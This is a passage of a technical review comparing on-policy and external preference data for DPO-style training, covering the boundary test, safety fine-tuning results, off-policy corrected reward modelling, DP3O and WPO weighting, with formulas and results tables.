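| Written by Zephyr | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The Llama pairs were of higher quality than the UltraFeedback pairs. In a length-controlled comparison judged by GPT-4, a random Llama response beat the chosen UltraFeedback response 58.8% of the time. The Llama pairs were also less diverse by the paper's measure, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of a pair's two responses under the model in training. This difference fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback but stayed near zero for the Llama pairs and the own pairs. It measures contrast within a pair rather than variety across the dataset. Length also affects it, so a long and a short response can count as diverse even when they give the same answer.

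### What this rules out about distribution shift

Distribution shift can't be the whole explanation, because a policy's own pairs match what it currently writes but aren't always the best training data. In Zephyr's first round, UltraFeedback beat Zephyr's own pairs by 7 points. Another model's responses can also produce a large gain. Llama's did as well as Zephyr's own in the first round and improved Zephyr by 8.6 points in the second.

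Distance from Zephyr could still reduce the gain. Replacing UltraFeedback with Llama pairs changed this distance, but it also raised the quality and lowered the contrast. Sun and colleagues call Llama-3 distant from Zephyr but do not measure whether its responses are further from Zephyr's than UltraFeedback's are. The equal gains in the first round could mean that distance had no effect, or that higher quality made up for it.

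In the second round, training on Zephyr's own pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate 4 points higher than training on the Llama pairs, as we would expect if pairs further from the policy make worse training data. But nobody compared the quality of the two sets, and without the length adjustment the models' win rates were almost equal, at 36.9% and 37.0%. To isolate the effect of distance, an experiment would need pairs with matching rewards and contrast that differ only in how probable they are under the policy.

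Quality alone doesn't explain the results either. Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response's quality matters most in DPO, which fits the second round's results. But in the first round, the Llama pairs were better written and still gave less than half the gain of UltraFeedback. The contrast between the responses in each pair remains a plausible reason, though the evidence comes from only one model.

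*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference tuning, supports the opposite view. Preference pairs written by aya-3B worked well for training aya-3B but improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, while EuroLLM-9B's own pairs improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the pairs, not to their quality. Training both models on the same aya-3B pairs is a useful control, but responses good enough to improve a small model may be no better than what a larger one already writes, so their quality relative to the model being trained still differs.

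### The boundary test

A developer about to refresh a dataset can use a test from the stage account to choose between the two kinds of pairs before training. The test needs a judge and a set of prompts that already have two external responses each.

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have the judge compare each of these with each external response, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
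3. Count the wins for each source over all prompts.
4. If the external responses win more often, treat the policy as being in the injection stage and train on the external pairs. Otherwise, train on its own.

Sun and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 held-out prompts, or 8,000 comparisons, and estimate its cost at 3.2% of one training epoch. The starting Zephyr won 40% of the comparisons, so the test selected external pairs. After a round on them it won 66%, and the test selected its own. Llama-3's three checkpoints won between 62% and 69%, and Phi-2's between 23% and 25%. (The paper's formula for this score counts external wins, which would reverse every verdict. The printed scores agree with the algorithm only as the share won by the policy.)

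With Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B added, the test picked the better source for 14 of 15 checkpoints. Nine of the 15 come from Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, whose win rates never reached 10%, which makes the result less impressive. Pythia got worse in its first round with either kind of pair.

The prediction was wrong only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. Zephyr's responses won 58% of the PairRM comparisons, yet further training on external pairs added 8.5 points, while training on its own pairs added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged them with an adjustment for length. However, the method they describe compares Zephyr's responses only with the chosen external responses in the GPT-4 evaluation, so the 46% may not contradict the PairRM result.

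The test also failed badly once with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. Llama-3 had won 66% after a round of training on external pairs, but training on its own pairs then cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%, whereas training on more external pairs would have lowered it by 0.7 points.

### Why counting wins might work

The theory behind the test starts from an ideal distribution in which a response's probability depends only on the judge's reward $r^*$:

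$$\pi_G(y\mid x)\propto e^{r^*(x,y)}$$

Sun and colleagues want the source that better approximates $\pi_G$, measured by how often the source's probabilities rank two responses in the same order as the judge. The external source's probabilities are unavailable, so they assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's. When the judge compares a response from the policy with one from the external source, the source of the winning response therefore counts as agreeing with the judge.

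The policies gave their own responses the higher probability in 84% to 97% of comparisons, but this can't be checked for the external source. Agreement on order is also a weaker result than the one the paper claims, because two distributions can agree on order without being identical. For example, if one implies that A beats B with probability 0.6 and the other implies 0.9, they agree perfectly by this measure.

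In practice, the test measures which source writes better responses in the judge's opinion, and it doesn't account for contrast. If a developer applied the same rule to the two external datasets, it would select the Llama pairs for Zephyr's first round because GPT-4 prefers Llama's responses, even though UltraFeedback worked far better in that round. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the same policy can be in different stages relative to different datasets or judges. The test chooses between two datasets, and they leave gradual blending to future work.

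### Safety training

In safety experiments, Wang, Chen and colleagues found evidence against the stage account, under which a model fresh from supervised fine-tuning should often need external pairs. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran DPO for three epochs on 10,000 pairs with prompts from the safety dataset SafeRLHF, varying only the source of the pairs.

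The safety test for each model used 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate is the percentage rated 5.

| Model | SafeRLHF's own pairs, labelled by people | GPT-4o response chosen, model's own rejected | Best and worst from 11 models | Best and worst of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22 | 53 | 25 | 10 |
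| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 56 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 25 | 52 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 35 | 66 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 66 | 39 | 29 |

The model's own pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. Pairs that set GPT-4o's response against the model's own did worst or close to worst, possibly because of the stylistic shortcut. The two middle-ranking datasets are more representative of external data in general. SafeRLHF's original pairs, which are wholly external, averaged 26%, compared with 14% for the model's own pairs. But people labelled the SafeRLHF pairs, while a reward model selected the model's own pairs, so the two datasets differ in judge as well as source. The 11-model pool, which also used a reward model, averaged 22%.

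Some of the gaps are too small to trust with only 100 requests, such as the 3 points between Qwen2's own pairs and the pool. The ranking also depends on the measure. Wang, Chen and colleagues report a second attack rate based on keywords, and by that measure the pool did as well as own pairs for one model and better for the other five. For Mistral v0.3, the rate was 12% with the pool and 68% with own pairs. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, because a keyword check can miss a refusal in unusual words. Still, the advantage of own pairs over a well-filtered pool is less certain than their advantage over GPT-4o's responses.

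Zephyr is also a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, yet external pairs improved its general helpfulness more than its own pairs did. For safety, the other Mistral models did better with their own pairs. The two findings may be compatible. The safety models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so they may have been past the injection stage for this kind of request, but nobody ran the boundary test on them. The recipes tested by Wang, Chen and colleagues scored almost the same on general ability, so their study cannot show whether external pairs would have made the same models more helpful.

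Pairs of a model's own responses can teach it to refuse only if it sometimes refuses already. If it refuses once in 100 attempts, two independent samples will contain one refusal and one compliant answer only 2% of the time, and in nearly all other pairs the judge has to choose between two harmful answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a possible case. Its 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model still complied with harmful requests after three attempts at DPO, which included both external pairs and pairs of the model's own responses. In one attempt the reward margin became perfect, but the model's free responses did not change at all. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples finally worked.

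Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, address the shortage by steering the model towards refusal while it generates its own training data. They filter this data with a separate safety model, then apply ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen3-0.6B, this method produced a safer model than GRPO did and preserved reasoning about as well, in roughly a seventh of the time.

Other work on fine-tuning reasoning models suggests that distance from the model's own distribution is itself harmful. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models lost more reasoning ability the further the safety data was from their own distribution, and rewriting the data to resemble their own output recovered much of the loss. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better balance of safety and reasoning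 when the model trains on responses it has just sampled than when it learns from an external teacher or from its own stored responses. Neither method is DPO, and their training data has no rejected responses, so a stylistic difference between chosen and rejected responses cannot explain the damage.

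## Labelling fresh responses with a judge trained on old ones

Adding fresh responses reduces the distribution shift between the training data and the policy's outputs, but the new responses need labels. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and an answer checker only works for questions with known answers. For other prompts, developers usually use a reward model, which they may have trained on the same pairs they now want to supplement. Few of those pairs resemble the new responses, so labelling these responses introduces a distribution shift for the reward model.

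Tang and colleagues measured this shift. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters as a substitute for people's true preferences and relabelled the old pairs with it. They then trained a smaller judge on those labels and used it to label the policy's samples throughout online training. The judge agreed with the large model less often as the policy moved away from the old pairs.

### How the sampler shapes the judge

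Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more labels of the same kind would not fix the problem. In the standard pipeline, the starting checkpoint generates all the reward model's training pairs. If the reward model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, reducing its errors on some responses means leaving errors on others. Training prioritises accuracy on responses that the starting checkpoint generates often, even after the policy has stopped generating them.

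Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. People prefer the medium answer to either of the others 73% of the time and have no preference between the short and long ones. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount of reward for each step in length. If the starting checkpoint writes the three answers with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, most pairs of different answers compare short with medium, and the longer answer usually wins. With unlimited labels, the best fit adds 0.35 reward per step. This gives the long answer a 59% chance of beating the medium one, although people prefer it only 27% of the time.

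A policy trained on this reward writes longer answers. Once its probabilities for the three lengths are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, the best-fitting slope for its own pairs is −0.35 per step, so the old reward model's slope has the wrong sign. A reward model with a separate score for each length would fit both sets of pairs and avoid this error.

### Refitting without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues' method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, gives the old pairs the weights they would need to represent the current policy. Let $\pi_1$ be the starting checkpoint, $\pi_i$ the policy at stage $i$, and $R_\phi$ the reward model. The loss is

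$$\mathcal{L}_i(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\left[w_i\log\sigma\left(R_\phi(x,y_w)-R_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right],\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

The weight is the product of the two responses' importance ratios. The probability of the label cancels because people's choice between two given responses does not depend on which model wrote them. In the length example, short-medium pairs get a weight of 0.22, medium-long pairs 4.5 and short-long pairs 1. Refitting with these weights gives −0.35 without new labels. In the earlier DPO example, one response's log-probability rose by 3 and the other's fell by 2, so the pair would get a weight of $e^{3-2}$, or about 2.7.

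An exact correction would refit the reward model after every policy update, which is too expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead work in stages:

1. Sample pairs from the starting checkpoint, label them and fit the reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against this reward model with PPO for 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Compute each old pair's weight under the current policy and refit the reward model.
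4. Make the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty, reset the optimiser and PPO's value network, which predicts rewards, and return to step 2.

Computing the weights requires the starting checkpoint's probability for every stored response, so the method does not suit a dataset written by unknown models. The formula stays valid because a language model gives every response some positive probability, but if no stored pair contains response C, reweighting cannot add it. Very large weights also make the fit noisy.

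### What the correction achieved

The experiments covered Reddit summaries and a version of the AlpacaFarm chat data limited to short prompts and answers. Each starting model wrote about 278,000 pairs, which an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labelled in place of people. The same Skywork model then judged how often each trained policy beat the dataset's reference responses. These are the win rates in percent, with three stages for the corrected method:

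| Task and model | Starting model | DPO | PPO | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 (GRPO) | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

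Only the first row averages several runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.7 points for PPO and the corrected method. The corrected method has a large advantage on summaries, but its gains on chat are small enough that those experiments need repeating. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced Skywork as both labeller and evaluator, the win rate for Pythia 1B summaries was 70.4% with the corrected method and 57.0% with PPO. The corrected method took 653 minutes in total, compared with 549 for PPO.

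Much of the improvement comes from moving the reference model (step 4). In a single run, PPO reached 59.6%, moving the reference model without refitting the reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. As in semi-online DPO, a moving reference model weakens the penalty for leaving the starting checkpoint. Ackermann and colleagues also tried lowering the penalty in PPO, which helped but did not match the full method.

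The weights may have contributed very little. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% starting-checkpoint probability and 10% policy probability, which caps the weight at 10. They then raised the result to the power of 0.001, so the largest possible weight is about 1.002, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less probable still has a weight of 0.90. They describe this as roughly a geometric mean of the token ratios, but a geometric mean over the 106-token chat responses would need a power of about 0.009. Powers up to 0.03 also beat PPO, with no clear trend.

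Because the weights are so close to equal, the remaining gain could come from refitting the reward model rather than from the weighting. A second reward model trained on the same pairs may make different mistakes, in which case the policy can't keep exploiting the first model's mistakes. An unweighted refit would test this, but the ablation doesn't include one. The best evidence for the weighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights there, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages while PPO stagnated.

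Ackermann and colleagues also tested an alternative that adds fresh responses without needing a reliable judge. It samples ten replies per prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a reply from the largest group as preferred to one from another group. The reward model then trains on these pairs. This method did worse than PPO in three of the four settings, although they had to write their own implementation of it.

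### Whether new samples add information

A reward model fitted only to old pairs cannot add information about people's preferences, however many fresh responses it labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, base this on the data processing inequality from information theory. If the new labels depend on people's preferences only through the old dataset, they cannot contain more information about those preferences than the old dataset does.

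In the earlier example, the old pairs compared only A with B. A reward model fitted to those pairs can still rank A against C, but the ranking depends on the model's initial weights and on how similar the responses are. If the model wrongly scores C highly, using it to label more samples of C will repeat the mistake.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that offline and online preference training have the same solution, regardless of the data's coverage, if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions. The proof assumes perfect optimisation, and in practice they found a gap on Reddit summaries. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, they trained Pythia models with offline DPO and reward models on the same preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 responses per prompt, and they paired the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Online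 DPO performed better with the same loss, hyperparameters and number of updates. A round of online DPO also improved the policy trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

This comparison rules out outside information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freshness. Choosing the best and worst of 25 responses also creates a stronger contrast than an ordinary pair and gives the policy a better response to imitate.

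Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that the origin of the old pairs matters. The original summary pairs came from a mixture of models. When they replaced these with samples from the SFT checkpoint, labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO from that checkpoint only roughly matched offline DPO. A round of online DPO after offline training still helped. These results are consistent with fresh samples helping mainly when the old ones no longer match the policy, although the experiment also changed the labeller.

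Swamy and colleagues instead favour the generation-verification gap as an explanation. Recognising a good summary may be easier than writing one, so the reward model can learn a relatively simple rule from the old pairs. Online training then only has to find a policy that does well by that rule, whereas offline DPO has to learn the policy directly. Two results support this explanation. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies did, and a reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries almost as well as a larger one. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that redundant samples simply make optimisation easier.

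### Fresh samples or a separate judge

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested the judge's contribution more directly. They used 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with Pythia 2.8B as the policy in the main comparison. They trained a separate reward model from the same SFT checkpoint and on the same pairs as offline DPO. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a different third of the prompts, so it used no extra prompts. The policy generated eight responses per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst.

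Like Swamy and colleagues, they argue from the data processing inequality that this procedure should have no informational advantage. They attribute much of the gap to the explicit preference model, meaning the separate reward model, as opposed to the policy's implicit rewards. Their method, DP3O, passes this model's judgements to the policy without sampling any new responses. If $\hat p$ is the model's probability that the recorded winner is better, the loss for a pair is

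$$-t\log\sigma(m_\theta)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-m_\theta),\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

where $m_\theta$ is the usual DPO margin. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and lower values rely more on the reward model. The gradient weight becomes $t-\sigma(m_\theta)$. In the earlier worked pair, the margin of 0.5 gives a DPO weight of 0.378. With $\hat p=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the weight falls to 0.178, so a doubtful label has less influence.

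The table gives win rates averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's chosen responses. The evaluator was a gold reward model based on Mistral 7B.

| Method | New responses? | Source of the preference signal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | original labels | 63.3% |
| DP3O | no | original labels and separate reward model | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO | yes | policy's implicit rewards | 66.8% |
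| Iterative DPO | yes | separate reward model | 72.7% |
| Iterative DP3O | yes | separate reward model's probabilities | 74.3% |

DP3O gained 4.7 points over offline DPO without any fresh responses, half as much as iterative DPO gained. Softening all labels by a constant amount reduced the score to 54.7%, so the reward model's probabilities must have been useful in themselves. Without a separate reward model, iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 3.5 points, which includes the benefit of choosing among eight responses. Adding a reward model contributed another 5.9 points. DP3O took 1.55 hours and iterative DPO took 2.67.

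These numbers have no error bars, and the description of the experiment is inconsistent. According to the main text, the gold model relabelled the training pairs, but according to the appendix it was used only for evaluation. The learning rates are equal in the main text, but in the appendix the separate reward model's rate is ten times the policy's. Some of the reward model's advantage as a judge may therefore come from tuning. On larger models, DP3O had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, with 17.6% against 15.1% for Mistral 7B and 19.3% against 18.2% for Llama 3 8B. The DPO scores were taken from earlier work.

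A poor judge can make fresh samples harmful. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, DP3O overtook iterative DPO, at 59.6% to 54.4%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO still won 52% of comparisons with the starting model, but iterative DPO won only 17%. Random errors in the original labels partly cancel over many pairs, but a reward model that has learned a wrong rule applies it to every new response. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses probably makes the damage worse.

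### Which comparisons isolate freshness

Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the pairs hurt training, even though both runs used the same responses and labels, so a separate judge can't explain the difference. They conclude that on-policy sampling matters in itself. They also found that offline policies with higher classification accuracy did not generate better responses, so making the policy a better implicit judge may not improve its responses.

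Other comparisons that seem to measure freshness differ in what the judge learned from and in what else changed:

| Comparison | What the judge learned from | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: original or shuffled order | the old pairs | none |
| Swamy and colleagues: online or offline DPO | the old pairs | new labels, best and worst of 25 |
| Zhang and colleagues: iterative DPO with implicit rewards, or offline DPO | the old pairs | new labels, best and worst of 8 |
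| Lanchantin and colleagues: short or long intervals on chat | separate data, in every run | none by design |
| Kim and colleagues: on-policy or off-policy rounds | separate data, in both runs | five times as many labelled pairs on-policy |
| Guo and colleagues: online or offline DPO | separate data, online only | human labels offline |

The shuffling experiment and the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues best isolate the effect of using fresh responses. The chat runs do use outside information, but it comes from the same reward model in every run. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, only the online policy receives outside information, through PaLM 2-L's judgements.

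## Weighting old pairs by their current probability: WPO

Refreshing a dataset requires new samples and a judge to label them, but a developer who has neither can still change how much each stored pair counts. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO; Zhou and Agrawal, 2024) multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight that grows with the probability of its two responses under the current policy. Pairs that the policy is now unlikely to generate therefore have less influence on training. DPO already requires the policy's log-probabilities, so the weight adds almost no computation.

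### A dataset that nobody could collect

The weight comes from a thought experiment. Suppose we pick a random prompt from the dataset and sample two responses from the current policy. If the dataset contains a label for exactly these two responses, we keep the pair with its label. Otherwise we discard the samples and try again. Every pair we keep comes from the current policy and needs no new preference judgement.

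In practice almost nothing would survive. The responses in the worked pair have log-probabilities of −42 and −50, so the policy would produce both of them in about two attempts out of $10^{40}$. But there is no need to run the procedure, because we can calculate what the surviving dataset would contain. The chance of sampling $y_w$ and $y_l$, in either order, is $2\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The factor of 2 is the same for every pair, so each stored pair appears among the survivors in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. Using that product as a weight on the original dataset has the same effect:

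$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\log\sigma(m_\theta)\right],\qquad w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

### Keeping the weight out of the gradient

The weight depends on the policy, but the trainer treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), who apply WPO to speech synthesis in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, explain that the model could otherwise reduce the loss by changing the weight.

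For the worked pair, the loss is 0.474, and the DPO gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of $0.1\times0.378$, or about 0.038. If the weight were part of the gradient, a second term would lower the log-probabilities of both responses with a strength of 0.474, because lowering them reduces the weight and therefore the loss. This term would be more than 12 times as strong as the DPO term, so the policy would learn to stop writing the chosen response as well as the rejected one.

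Treating the weight as a constant also matches the thought experiment, where sampling only determines which pairs the model trains on, as in online DPO.

### Normalising by length

Raw probabilities are unusable as weights because a few pairs, most of them with short responses, would dominate every batch. If the responses in two pairs are all 100 tokens long, and the average log-probability per token is −0.7 in one pair and −0.8 in the other, the first pair's raw weight is $e^{20}$ (nearly 500 million) times the second's.

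WPO therefore uses the average log-probability per token:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The first of the two 100-token pairs now gets only 1.22 times the weight of the second. In the worked pair, the chosen response averages −0.7 per token and the rejected one −1.0, so the pair's weight is

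$$e^{-0.7}\times e^{-1.0}\approx0.50\times0.37\approx0.18$$

The pair's contribution to the loss falls from 0.474 to 0.087. Its weight matters only relative to those of other pairs. If two external responses average a log-probability of −1.5 per token, their pair has a weight of 0.05, less than a third of the first pair's weight.

Normalisation makes training feasible, but the resulting geometric mean is no longer the frequency with which a pair would be kept in the thought experiment. It also barely reflects how far the policy has moved since collection. Under the starting checkpoint, which wrote the worked pair, the responses had average log-probabilities of −0.75 and −0.96 per token, which gives a weight of 0.181. The current weight is 0.183, even though the policy has become 2.7 times as likely to produce this pair in two samples. The normalised weight mainly measures how predictable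 the text is under the policy.

### What sampled alignment changes

The basic weight penalises prompts that allow many good continuations, relative to those with nearly fixed answers, because the policy spreads its probability over the continuations. This happens even when the policy has just written both responses.

Suppose that on an open-ended prompt the policy always chooses among four equally likely tokens. Any response sampled from it has a weight of 0.25. On a more predictable prompt, the policy always chooses between a token with a probability of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.1, and a long sampled response typically has a weight of 0.72. Because the weights of the two responses in a pair are multiplied, the pair from the predictable prompt counts about eight times as much, although both pairs are fully on-policy.

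Sampled alignment corrects for this by dividing each token's probability by the value to expect when the policy samples a token at that position:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. It equals 0.25 for the open-ended prompt and 0.82 for the predictable one, so the typical weights become 1 and 0.88. The policy's own samples now count about equally for every prompt, and responses it would be unlikely to write count less. This is useful in a refreshed dataset, where the basic weight could be higher for an old response to a predictable prompt than for a new response to an open-ended one.

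### Results with old and hybrid data

Zhou and Agrawal tested WPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The off-policy runs used UltraFeedback pairs. For a hybrid dataset, they sampled five responses to each prompt from the model about to be trained and added one from GPT-4 Turbo. These six responses give 15 possible pairs. Ten contain only the model's own responses, and the other five include the GPT-4 Turbo response.

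The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five random seeds.

| Model | Data | DPO | WPO | Gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Off-policy | 20.6 | 24.4 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | Hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 | Off-policy | 28.2 | 33.8 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 | Hybrid | 44.2 | 45.8 | 1.6 |

These results are from 2024 and use older models, but the comparison between the losses is still informative. The experiments use five seeds, more than most in this area, and the gains on off-policy data are large enough to take seriously. The 1.6-point gain for Llama 3 on hybrid data is less certain, because all five runs were scored on the same 805 prompts, and repeating the training does not reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

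If WPO works by compensating for old data, it should help less when the model generated much of the data. The Llama 3 results fit this prediction, but Mistral gained slightly more from weighting on the hybrid dataset.

Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the loss. Plain DPO gained 17.3 points on Mistral and 16.0 on Llama 3 when the hybrid dataset replaced the old one. We can't attribute the whole gain to fresh samples, because the hybrid dataset also adds responses from GPT-4 Turbo, which is the opponent in the benchmark. A model may do well on that benchmark just because it has learned to write like its opponent.

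In a separate comparison, Mistral did better with external pairs and Llama 3 with its own, the same split that Sun and colleagues found. It is therefore still necessary, even with reweighting, to check whether a model's own responses are good enough to learn from.

### The missing sampler

Ackermann and colleagues identified a gap in the thought experiment. Making old pairs represent the policy's responses requires the full importance ratio, but WPO leaves out its denominator, the sampler's probability. WPO's weight is proportional to the full ratio only if the sampler gave every possible response the same probability. No useful language model does this, because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish.

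The surviving pairs in the thought experiment are not on-policy data, even though the policy generated all of them. A pair survives only if the dataset already contains it, and the sampler determined which pairs the dataset contains. The more often the sampler wrote a response, the more entries there are to match it. With raw probabilities as weights, WPO therefore averages over pairs in which each response has a probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\mu(y\mid x)$, where $\mu$ is the sampler, so it favours pairs that both the policy and the sampler are likely to write.

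The earlier example with short, medium and long answers shows the effect. The sampler wrote them with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the policy now writes them with probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Counting only pairs of different answers, the shares are:

| Pair | In the old dataset | After raw WPO weighting | If the policy wrote the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 69% | 45% | 15% |
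| Medium and long | 15% | 45% | 69% |
| Short and long | 15% | 10% | 15% |

WPO corrects only about half of the error in the two most important shares. It underweights the comparisons that matter most for training the current policy, which are between answers the policy has learned to produce but the sampler seldom produced.

Raw WPO weights would distort even a fresh dataset. If the policy were still identical to the sampler, every pair should have a weight of 1, but raw weights would raise the share of short-medium pairs from 69% to 91%. This is because sampling already reflects the policy's higher probability for those answers, and the weights apply it a second time.

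Ackermann and colleagues say that the length-normalised and aligned versions have the same fundamental flaw. This is true for old pairs, because none of these versions uses the sampler's probabilities. But for fresh pairs, sampled alignment largely removes the double counting, because it gives the policy's own responses weights close to 1.

They also accept that WPO is a reasonable heuristic when the sampler is unavailable, although they think developers usually have access to it. That is a safe assumption for someone who generated the dataset from a saved checkpoint. But UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 models, so computing the denominator would mean recovering the model and sampling settings behind each response, whereas WPO only needs the text.

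### Later tests of the weight

Ackermann and colleagues' results comparing WPO with DPO are mixed, although they write that WPO consistently improved on DPO. On Reddit summaries, WPO's win rate was higher than DPO's by 3.3, 1.0 and 1.2 points for three models and 0.3 points lower for a fourth. On chat, it was 1.5 and 3.1 points lower. Only the comparison with the 3.3-point gain used more than one seed, and WPO's standard deviation there was 2.2 points.

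This test was narrower than the original. The starting checkpoint generated all the pairs, so the only shift to correct was the gradual one during training. The experiments also used the basic length-normalised weight, the only version in the public code, and so did not test sampled alignment. Weighting did not prevent the decline from longer training on summaries, where both methods got worse after 100,000 samples.

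The speech study by Vu and colleagues, from October 2026, found no consistent winner either. They trained two speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, which generate speech as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. The chosen responses were expert speech, either human recordings or output from a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS, and the rejected ones came from the model being trained.

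Direct training used the expert's complete speech as the chosen response throughout. A two-stage alternative, called the bridge, began with responses that the expert started and the model finished, much as in InCo-DPO. It then switched to complete expert responses and newly sampled rejected ones. The table gives word error rates in percent on the LibriTTS and SEED test sets; lower is better.

| Model and expert | Training | LibriTTS: DPO | LibriTTS: WPO | SEED: DPO | SEED: WPO |
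|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, human | Direct | 4.59 | 4.81 | 6.33 | 6.58 |
| CosyVoice, human | Bridge | 4.26 | 4.18 | 5.77 | 4.87 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen | Direct | 3.27 | 3.22 | 2.60 | 3.29 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen | Bridge | 4.27 | 4.29 | 3.48 | 3.79 |
| GPT-SoVITS, human | Direct | 18.12 | 13.03 | 5.25 | 4.58 |
| GPT-SoVITS, human | Bridge | 9.50 | 9.49 | 4.87 | 5.49 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen | Direct | 7.54 | 7.59 | 4.46 | 4.77 |
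| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen | Bridge | 7.01 | 7.46 | 4.64 | 4.35 |

WPO had the lower error in 7 of the 16 comparisons. Its largest advantage was 5 points, for GPT-SoVITS with human recordings, where training had made the model much worse. WPO lessened this harm but did not improve on the model's 9.50% error rate before training.

A similar thing happened when Vu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 in direct training of CosyVoice on human recordings. The LibriTTS error rate rose from 3.9% before training to 29.8% with DPO and 25.6% with WPO. On a fixed set of the original model's own outputs, the average log-probability per token fell by 22.3 with DPO but by only 8.4 with WPO. The WPO weight may have limited this fall, since a pair counts for less as its rejected response becomes improbable. If so, it took effect far too late to prevent most of the rise in the error rate.

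These are single training runs, so small differences could easily be noise. All of them also used a second weight, which was highest for chosen responses of intermediate probability relative to the model's own responses. When that weight was tested with DPO, equal weights gave an error rate of 4.1%, compared with 4.3% for the default. The weight has a different shape from WPO's, but here too, using the policy's probabilities to rank pairs brought no benefit.

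### Does it matter which response is fresh?

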